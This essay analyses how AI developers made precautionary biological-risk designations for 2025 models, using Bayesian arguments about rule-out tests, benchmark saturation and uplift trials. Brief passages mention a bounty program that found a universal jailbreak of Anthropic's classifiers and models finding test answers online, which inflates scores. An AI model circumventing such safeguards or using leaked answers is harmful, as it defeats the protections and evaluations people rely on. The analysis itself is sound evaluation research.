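ChatGPT Agent was much better than o3 at searching the web. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that it scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, compared with 50% for o3. How much browsing helps on biology questions varies. It raised o3's score for tacit knowledge by 7 points and deep research's by 4, but did not improve the score of o4-mini, a smaller model. On ProtocolQA, deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without.

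Browsing also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model can sometimes look up the answers to the test, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. In the web version of the February card, *Deep research*, OpenAI explains that answer keys and even online discussions of a test can inflate a score. On professional-level hacking challenges, deep research's success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

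To address this, OpenAI blocks certain websites during a test and writes questions that it never publishes. But an attacker could use the blocked websites. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocks a public library of laboratory protocols, so the scores may understate how much the model would help someone in practice.

The model's help could also be overstated. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools includes search engines, so a fact that a novice could easily have found then is not uplift. The model provides uplift if it finds and connects material that the novice would have missed or misunderstood. In a post that Nolan quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that it was "definitely not true today" that models only provide what a search would find. SecureBio's literature questions are some evidence for Barak's claim, but they compare ChatGPT Agent with o3, not with a person using a search engine.

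### A trial with novices

OpenAI compared how novices performed with ChatGPT Agent and with search engines, but it tested the product with its safeguards on. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and technology fields other than biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and the other with search engines and other resources but no language model.

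On the first topic, participants averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On the second, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Expressed as ratios, like Anthropic's results, these are uplifts of 1.13 and 0.98. Based on OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals, the true effect could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the first topic, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on the second.

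OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The trial is reasonable evidence against an effect of that size, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

This result is consistent with the designation, which concerns the model without its safeguards. OpenAI reported no equivalent trial of the helpful-only version and had only experts' opinions on how much a novice would gain from it.

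### Why ChatGPT Agent and not o3?

The published results for the two models look much alike.

| Test | Human level | o3 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% (experts) | Above 20% on all five stages | Above 20% on all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 43% in April, below 42% after correction | Highest of the models, but below 42% |
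| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Between the two |
| Ten literature questions | Not given | 1.5 correct | 4 correct |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, had questioned o3's status before ChatGPT Agent came out. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached the "on the cusp" judgment or what results would change its mind. He thought o3's results "seem to suggest that o3 does have dangerous bio capabilities". High scores on such tests are only weak evidence of danger, so this goes too far, but he was right that they did not rule it out. The July designation made the problem harder to ignore, because OpenAI now treated ChatGPT Agent as possibly dangerous and o3, which had similar scores, as safe enough to stay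 below High.

OpenAI's cumulative argument is a good answer to a developer that only ever compares a new model with the last one. If OpenAI had cleared ChatGPT Agent for being only slightly better than o3, it could have cleared the next model for being only slightly better than ChatGPT Agent, and continued in this way past any threshold. Suppose that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that $h_i$ is the chance that model $i$ crosses it if no earlier model has. The chance that the $n$th model is above the threshold is then

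$$P_n = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

If each release has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold (an invented figure), the chance that the latest model is above it is 34% after four releases and 41% after five. A series of small steps can therefore produce a large risk even though no single step looks alarming.

ChatGPT Agent's similarity to o3 also offered limited reassurance. Anthropic could compare Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged to be sufficiently far from its threshold. OpenAI had no such reference model, because it had been describing its best models as close to High since February. A new model that matches one already in doubt, and searches the literature better, deserves at least as much caution. Mowshowitz defended the decision on similar grounds, writing that the time to use safeguards is "when you might need them".

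However, this argument only explains why OpenAI had to set a limit somewhere. In the example, the fifth model is only seven percentage points more likely than the fourth to be above the threshold. A developer that accepts the fourth but not the fifth needs a limit on that probability between 34% and 41%, and OpenAI has not published one. In August, Wallace and colleagues gave a threshold for a new troubleshooting test, the score of the 80th-percentile expert, but that was too late to explain the July decision.

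The ability to browse wasn't new either, since deep research could already search and combine sources in February. The experts who tried deep research doubted that it would fully enable the average novice, and the experts who tried ChatGPT Agent in July still thought that inexperienced users would lack laboratory skills. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a post by Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, that defines High more loosely, as covering a model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse "even if risk isn't certain". The framework does not include those words, and o3 would probably have qualified under that definition too.

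The cumulative argument therefore justifies caution about ChatGPT Agent but not OpenAI's different treatment of o3. SecureBio's findings gave OpenAI some reason to distinguish the two models, but the measured difference rests on ten questions chosen to favor literature search. It seems more likely that OpenAI had become less willing to accept uncertainty that already existed about o3. If so, the designation is nearly as much evidence about o3 as about ChatGPT Agent.

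OpenAI's decision to keep o3 below High mattered when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and no refusals. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and about the same on SecureBio's. The researchers reported that these results contributed to the decision to release the model, and they stressed that o3 itself was below High. They also warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High "without any clear step change improvements", the same concern OpenAI had raised about ChatGPT Agent. If OpenAI later changes its mind about the danger, it can add protections to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already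 downloaded.

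## How much does a failure to rule out danger tell us about capability?

A precautionary designation is evidence of danger only if developers are more likely to designate a dangerous model than a safe one. If OpenAI would have treated a harmless successor to o3 as High just as readily as a dangerous one, its decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If D stands for the designation, and "above" and "below" refer to the capability threshold, then

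$$\frac{P(\text{above}\mid D)}{P(\text{below}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{above})}{P(\text{below})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{above})}{P(D\mid\text{below})}$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the designation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### A worked example

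Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is above the threshold. The developer gives it a rule-out evaluation, on which 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones score above the cutoff. The developer could also use a rule-in evaluation, on which 50% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones score above the cutoff. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is above the threshold |
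|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 10% |
| High score on the rule-out test | 2.4 | 21% |
| Low score on the rule-out test | 0.08 | 1% |
| High score on the rule-in test | 25 | 74% |
| Low score on the rule-in test | 0.5 | 5% |

A high score on the rule-out test roughly doubles the probability that a model is dangerous, but the model is still probably safe. A low score is far more informative because dangerous models rarely get one. On the rule-in test, a high score is more informative because it makes danger likely. A low score only halves the probability, since half of all dangerous models score low.

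Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), called this asymmetry a "weird one-directionality" in a 2024 essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*.

The starting probability matters too, so two people who agree about the test can still disagree about the model. After a high score on the rule-out test, someone who began at 1% would end at only about 2%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 70%.

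A designation also cannot be stronger evidence than the results behind it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a theorem from information theory to show that rescoring or aggregating a result cannot add to the evidence it contains. Someone who had seen everything Anthropic's decision-makers saw could ignore the label "ASL-3". The label is useful to outsiders mainly because Anthropic kept some of its results private. Anthropic had also planned to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model whether or not the model needed them. If it would have done so regardless of the scores, the upgrade itself had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means it was no evidence about the model's capability.

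### How accurate are the real tests?

Nobody knows the true error rates of the biological tests. Kaur explains that to measure how often a test catches dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shown that any model was above its biological threshold in 2025, so neither had a positive control.

It is easier to estimate how often a test flags safe models, if we accept the developers' judgments about which models were safe. Several models that Anthropic and OpenAI had judged below their thresholds beat the human average on SecureBio's virology questions, so by 2025 a high score on these questions was weak evidence of danger. The first of Anthropic's long virology tasks was more informative, because Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in line and Sonnet 4 did not.

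Anthropic's planning trial allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a model is dangerous if its true uplift is above 2.8, and that Anthropic clears a model only if the whole 95% interval is below that line. (Anthropic did not adopt such a rule.) With nine people per group, and with the published ± figures read as standard deviations, the measured uplift would have to be below about 1.9. Anthropic would almost never clear a model with a true uplift of 3.5, but it would also often fail to clear safe ones:

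| True uplift of a safe model | Chance that the trial fails to clear it | Likelihood ratio against a model with an uplift of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13% | About 8 |
| 2.0 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 93% | 1.1 |

A failure to rule out danger would be fairly good evidence that the model was not far below the high-risk threshold, but almost no evidence about whether it was just above or just below it.

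### When is it worth acting on a small probability?

A developer does not need to believe that a model is probably dangerous before it adds protections. If the protections cost $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ from a dangerous model, they are worth applying when the probability of danger, $p$, satisfies

$$pL > C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Kaur derives a similar rule for a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should allow the release only if the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of about 1%.

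Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers AI systems that would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also help them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, such systems would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of roughly $100 billion.

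Suppose that one company's protections cost $100 million a year and would prevent only a tenth of that loss, since attackers could turn to other companies' models. Both figures are invented. The protections would then be worth applying at any probability above 1%. Righetti's estimate is also very uncertain. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave a median of about 6,000 additional deaths, which would raise the break-even probability to 2%. It would be higher still if a model could cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold while giving much less help than Righetti assumes, which is possible.

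In the earlier example, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before any test. If the bar for protection is 1%, the developer should protect the model unless a test lowers that probability below 1%. This is essentially Anthropic's rule that a model needs the stronger protections unless the company can make a case that it doesn't. The rule makes sense if the possible loss is large and the prior probability is not tiny, but it also means a company can designate a model high-risk without finding anything alarming.

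An outsider can infer from a reasonable developer's decision only that its estimate of the probability passed the bar. The estimate could have been 2% or 60%. Neither company has published its estimate or its bar, which is common across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers use capability as a proxy for risk when they set thresholds, and do not state how likely or severe a harm would have to be.

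Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to fill this gap by defining common thresholds in terms of expected harm, which is the number of attacks times their chance of success times the harm from each success. They made a tentative calculation for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support one. Too few sophisticated biological attacks have occurred to measure how often each step succeeds, with or without AI.

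Surveys are a partial substitute, but their answers are hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already had.

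Experts who imagined a model passing the test in the 2030s may have pictured one far more capable than o3 in other ways, so their forecasts don't show that o3 had made an epidemic five times as likely. A later survey by the same institute gives some reason for this caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a different group about a hypothetical laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That result would be direct evidence that AI helps with physical work, yet it raised the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

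In the first survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. If this is right, the two safeguards together could greatly reduce the risk, but the estimates don't separate the effect of each.

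### What happens when every model fails to be ruled out?

Rule-out tests become less useful as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark as saturated when many models score near the top and it no longer separates them well. On a danger test, safe models also begin to score above the cutoff. If the test in the earlier example still flags 95% of dangerous models, the results change as follows.

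| Safe models flagged | Likelihood ratio of a high score | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 12% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags safe and dangerous models equally often, so neither a high score nor a low one changes the initial 10%.

Biological tests have moved down this table quickly. In a UK government study cited in Righetti's essay, language models improved from answering about 5% of 101 microbiology questions correctly in 2021 to 60% in 2023. Ho and Berg compared the published biology benchmarks and found that models had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. In July 2025, the month of OpenAI's designation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that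 most of the models it covered already exceeded its threshold for hazardous biological knowledge. In December, Bryce Cai of SecureBio said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that many of the biology tests his organization tracks were "pretty much saturated".

Benchmarks outside biology are saturated too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that a saturated benchmark may still be valid, but that small score differences on it no longer reliably indicate differences in ability.

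Developers can restore the ratio by writing harder tests, though models soon saturate these too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents on tasks that combine biology with programming. These tasks are more demanding than answering questions, but leading models already match or exceed human experts on them. Righetti warned in his essay that by 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every existing danger test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. This is close to what happened, except that Anthropic and OpenAI did add protections.

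The essay proposed that developers work backward from a "gold standard" trial that would settle the matter. Non-experts would have three months, $50,000 and a basic laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. A large difference between the groups would be strong rule-in evidence. Even then, Righetti was unsure whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. When one reader asked what would follow if both groups did well, another answered that this would be alarming, but that safeguards on AI models would probably not reduce the danger.

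Saturation makes a company's first designation more informative than its later ones. Before May 2025, Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every model it had tested, so its failure to do so for Opus 4 was new. Once new models routinely score above the cutoffs, we should expect another designation whether or not the latest model is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues list several later Claude and GPT models that the companies gave the same designations.

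The later models may still be more dangerous. As models improve, the prior probability that a new one is above the threshold should rise, even if test results no longer change that estimate. A designation in 2026 could therefore be more likely to be correct than one in 2025 while providing less new evidence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the common claim that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The paper predicted that developers would start with such arguments but no longer be able to use them as models improved. They would then have to show that people could not use the dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm. A developer that makes a precautionary designation can no longer make an inability argument, but this is not evidence that the model has dangerous abilities.

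### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's review of eight developers' publications on biological risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported at least some testing, but Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Because developers rarely run one another's private tests, outsiders could not say, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

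Much of the evidence came from question-and-answer benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative of the common benchmarks, because it covers practical problems that experts rarely write down. They were less impressed by the original ProtocolQA, because a real attacker could look up the correct version of a protocol.

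The tests also did not cover two obstacles that skeptics emphasize, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. People acquire the skill only by doing laboratory work, and the access is expensive and hard to arrange unnoticed. Ho and Berg accepted both points but thought skeptics might overstate them. Expert virologists do not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. A reader of Righetti's essay, who learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, similarly called basic laboratory technique "a very thin line of defense".

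Anterola and colleagues' model of an attack shows why these obstacles matter. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If the physical stages kept a novice's overall chance at one in a million, a language model that doubled the novice's chances at two stages that depend on information would raise it fourfold, to only four in a million. Most existing tests concern the stages where information matters. Anterola and colleagues add that this reassurance may not last, because laboratory automation and specialized biological software are weakening the physical barriers. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way, so an attack model that assumes a single route will underestimate the risk.

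Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because a modest likelihood ratio can still leave the probability of danger high enough to justify protections, and for a danger on this scale a fairly low probability is enough.

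More recent work supports their doubts about the tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and that a model can solve some tests of genetic-sequence analysis from simple statistical patterns, without much biological understanding. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large laboratory trial that found no significant uplift on its main measure. It adds that benchmarks test what a model can answer but not whether a novice can get that answer out of it and apply it over weeks of work.

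### A real warning or the limits of testing?

The designations can be read as a real warning. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 in the planning trial, on the long virology tasks and in the judgment of outside experts, and it is unlikely to have done better on all three by chance. The companies also had reasons to avoid the designations. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, or to test for them inadequately, because finding them can create extra safety work, so a company that reports such a concern anyway is more credible than one that reports none.

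How much weight the agreement deserves depends on how independent the results were. With the invented error rates used above, five independent high scores on rule-out tests would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 89%. If the five tests all measured exactly the same thing, they would count as one, and the probability would be 21%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that positive results with a shared source, such as the same shortcut or the same contamination, carry less evidence than their number suggests. Kaur gives a standard approximation for the effective number of results,

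$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

when all $n$ results belong to one group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.7 and the probability of danger is about 32%.

Anthropic's results were probably far from independent. Deloitte graded the plans, helped develop the virology tasks and did the red-teaming, so a mistaken assumption by its staff about what matters to an attacker could have affected all three. The results were also mixed, since Opus 4 scored well below the cutoff on the questions about biological weapons. With the same invented error rates, it takes almost three independent high scores to cancel out one low score. Anthropic's unreliable grading makes that low score weaker evidence, but it should still be given some weight.

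The designations may instead reflect the limits of testing. Both companies relied mainly on tests that could not show that a model was dangerous, and neither had a precise threshold for judging the results. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a good capability threshold lets experts agree, from the test results, on whether a model has crossed it. The biological thresholds did not meet that standard in 2025. Larger trials might have cleared Opus 4 or shown that it was dangerous, and in either case Anthropic would not have needed a precautionary designation.

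This second reading fits ChatGPT Agent better than Opus 4. Most of the agent's scores were similar to those of o3, which OpenAI had kept below High, so those scores could not show whether the agent had reached High. The remaining evidence is mainly SecureBio's findings. The first reading is right that Opus 4 was considerably more capable than its predecessor, but it is easier to detect that a model has improved than that it has crossed a vaguely defined line. The evidence that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice obtain and use a weapon was much weaker. Someone who thought this unlikely before the tests could reasonably have still thought so afterward and supported the protections anyway.

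## What besides capability affects when a designation is made?

A designation depends only partly on a model's abilities. Before testing its next leading model, Anthropic decided to protect it, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for later updates. The wording of a company's framework, the cost of protections and the amount of testing also affect the decision. In 2025, models with nearly the same biology scores received different designations or none.

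### Preparing early

Anthropic made its decision after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly to have the protections ready in time and partly to gain practice. It had seen some improvement in that model on tasks related to biological weapons and expected later models to be near the CBRN-3 threshold soon.

Anthropic tried out its new classifiers on the older model, Sonnet 3.7. These classifiers are separate AI models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find security flaws, to invite researchers to get past them. Perrigo reported that Anthropic's bounty program had found one universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000.

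Capability played some part in this decision, because Anthropic based it on a forecast of what its models would soon be able to do. But the forecast came from the trend in earlier models, not from tests of Opus 4.

OpenAI gave readiness even more weight when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI was treating gpt-5-thinking, the system's main reasoning model, as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". It describes the model as still "on the cusp" of High, the phrase OpenAI had been using since February.

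OpenAI would probably not have designated GPT-5 High if it had waited for a clear gain in capability. SecureBio found the helpful-only version of GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had kept below High. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on a new test of fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. o3 still had the best score on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT Agent had the best score on ProtocolQA.

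A designation can delay a release if the company has not finished its protections. Once they exist, applying them to another model is much easier. In early May, while Anthropic was still finalizing its safety measures, Jared Kaplan told Perrigo that "we really don't want to impact customers". Anthropic argues that its policy gives it a commercial reason to finish such work in time. We should therefore expect a company to make its first designation around the time its protections are ready, and to make later ones more freely. Both companies' behavior in 2025 fits this pattern, although a steady rise in capability would produce much the same behavior.

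### The wording of the frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework has an intermediate status that the other two lack. Each of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, has a lower "alert threshold" that warns the company a model may be getting close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and it added protections in the meantime. This is very close to what Anthropic did with Opus 4, but "early warning" sounds much milder than "ASL-3".

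Google DeepMind then changed its definition of the critical level. In August, a model reached that level if it gave a poorly resourced actor "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". In September, the company announced sharper definitions, and a model must now create "additional expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Expected harm depends on how likely people are to attempt an attack and succeed, as well as on what the model can do.

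Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) placed the company's new model below even the alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about as well on SecureBio's virology questions. The new definition may well be better, and the company also had red-teaming results in which experts found little help beyond what the web offers. But comparing only the two labels would wrongly suggest that Google's models had become less capable in biology.

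Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only for models "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, did not meet that threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company kept it under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and ran only voluntary automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet the threshold in September either, and Anthropic placed it under ASL-3 because it outscored Opus 4.1 on many tests. In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 after finding that it performed similarly to Sonnet 4.

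All three decisions depended heavily on an earlier judgment about another model, which saves time but also repeats any mistakes in that judgment. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 in May even though it had scored above the rule-out line on both long virology tasks. If that was a mistake, Anthropic may have been wrong about Haiku 4.5 too.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) takes another approach. It focuses on individual model behaviors, which xAI sorts into abuse potential (such as vulnerability to jailbreaks), concerning propensities (such as deceiving the user) and dual-use capabilities. A company that works this way can add biological safeguards without ever announcing anything comparable to "ASL-3" or "High".

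### The cost of protections

Protections make a model more expensive to run and less useful to some customers. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computing and thought they would inevitably block some legitimate work. It limited the disruption by aiming them only at biological weapons at first and by exempting some organizations it had vetted. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses.

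A designation can also require more security work. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Google DeepMind's framework requires less at its first CBRN threshold: the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. The company already met that level when it released Deep Think, so the early warning required little or no new security work.

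A High designation would probably have been most disruptive for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, so the designation would probably have stopped its release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model did not reach the High threshold, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it as a capable attacker might. Testing a model after trying to make it dangerous gives better evidence than most developers offer when they rule out a danger. OpenAI also considered how much the release would add to what was already available, and found that another open-weight model scored at or near the same level on most biological tests. That comparison is a reasonable way to assess the effects of a release, but it has no bearing on whether the model is above the threshold.

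Outside review of this work was limited. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the fine-tuned model. OpenAI accepted a recommendation only if it concerned testing for catastrophic risks and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI made opposite decisions in the same month about two models that were both close to o3 in capability. It treated GPT-5, which performed about as well as o3, as High. It declared the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues found somewhat weaker than o3, to be below High. The weaker model did get the lower designation, but the difference in capability was small. A High designation was also much less burdensome for GPT-5, because OpenAI could reuse the safeguards it had built for ChatGPT Agent. Outsiders can't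 separate the influence of this burden from that of the scores.

Companies also disagree about how bad an unnecessary refusal is. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, argues that refusing routine biological work weakens efforts such as early outbreak detection, and considers this and aiding misuse "equally serious". Kaur's regulator, who considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, would tolerate only about a 1% probability of danger, but would tolerate up to 50% if the two errors were equally bad. SpaceXAI was writing about refusals, not designations, but a developer with these priorities would need much stronger evidence before restricting a model.

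Competition can also make protections look less worthwhile. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that some protections will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. A company that thinks its rivals will leave their models unprotected can expect to bear the full burden of a designation for only part of the benefit.

### Danger as advertising

Critics often accuse AI companies of using warnings as advertising, because warning that a model might help someone build a weapon makes the model sound powerful and the company sound responsible. The usual reply is that a company that only wanted publicity could issue the warning without adding protections, which cost money and annoy customers.

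Some statements by company staff support the charge. Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modeling "suggests that this might be possible". His account is more alarming than the system card, which reported critical failures in every participant's plan.

Boaz Barak, quoted by Nolan, made a similar case for OpenAI's decision. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He wrote that ChatGPT Agent could narrow the knowledge gap if it had no safeguards, and that releasing it without them would have been "deeply irresponsible."

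Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and Barak works for OpenAI, so each benefits if the public believes that his company's models are powerful and its staff are careful. Neither backed these remarks with new results that outsiders could check. Their statements help explain the decisions but should not count as further evidence of what the models can do.

Publicity probably influences how companies talk about a designation more than whether they make one. Kaplan said that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively" to know that the model was risky, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if the aim were publicity. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 fits that aim even less well, since the company said its new flagship was about as capable in biology as a model from April.

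### Testing less and publishing late

As Ho and Berg pointed out, a company can also avoid extra safety work by not looking very hard for dangerous abilities. But this works only if the framework lets the company treat missing evidence as a reason to release a model with ordinary protections. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company ran few tests, it could not show that its model was far enough below the threshold, so it had to add protections. For example, Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 on the basis of automated tests alone.

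Outsiders can do little to correct this. As Perrigo pointed out, these policies are voluntary, each company judges its own compliance, and the only penalty for breaking them is possible damage to the company's reputation.

Late publication makes the problem worse. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". OpenAI had published its deep research card weeks after launching the product. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report.

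xAI has published more since then, so Ho and Berg's finding in June that it had reported no biological results is out of date. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, came out about a month after the model. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described largely similar testing, including tests of dual-use capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a separate assessment of CBRN capabilities, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes the Virology Capabilities Test.

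Among the other developers without designations in mid-2025, Meta had reported some biological testing by the time of Ho and Berg's review, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no results. Either company may have run tests privately, but outsiders could learn nothing from those results.

### How developers described their models in 2025

The table gives each developer's wording and what it meant for the biological or CBRN threshold at the time of release.

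| Model | Date (2025) | Developer's wording | Status of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May | Anthropic: "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Not ruled out |
| ChatGPT Agent | July | OpenAI: "treat this launch as High capability" | Not ruled out |
| Grok 4 | July | xAI: "evaluating model behaviors and implementing safeguards" | No comparable designation |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August | Google DeepMind: "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" | Not ruled out |
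| gpt-oss-120b | August | OpenAI: "did not reach High capability" | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | Anthropic: "as a precautionary measure" | Not ruled out |
| GPT-5 thinking | August | OpenAI: "on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" | Not ruled out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | Anthropic: "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Not ruled out |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October | Anthropic: "well below ASL-3 thresholds" | Ruled out |
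| Gemini 3 Pro | November | Google DeepMind: "CCL not reached" | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | Anthropic: ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" | Not ruled out, in firmer wording |

No developer said outright in these statements that a model had reached its threshold. Anthropic came closest with Opus 4.5, but the scores do not explain why its wording was firmer than for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88, all above the rule-in line of 0.8. One difference is that Opus 4.5 received a full assessment, including red-teaming and an uplift trial with experts, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had only automated tests.

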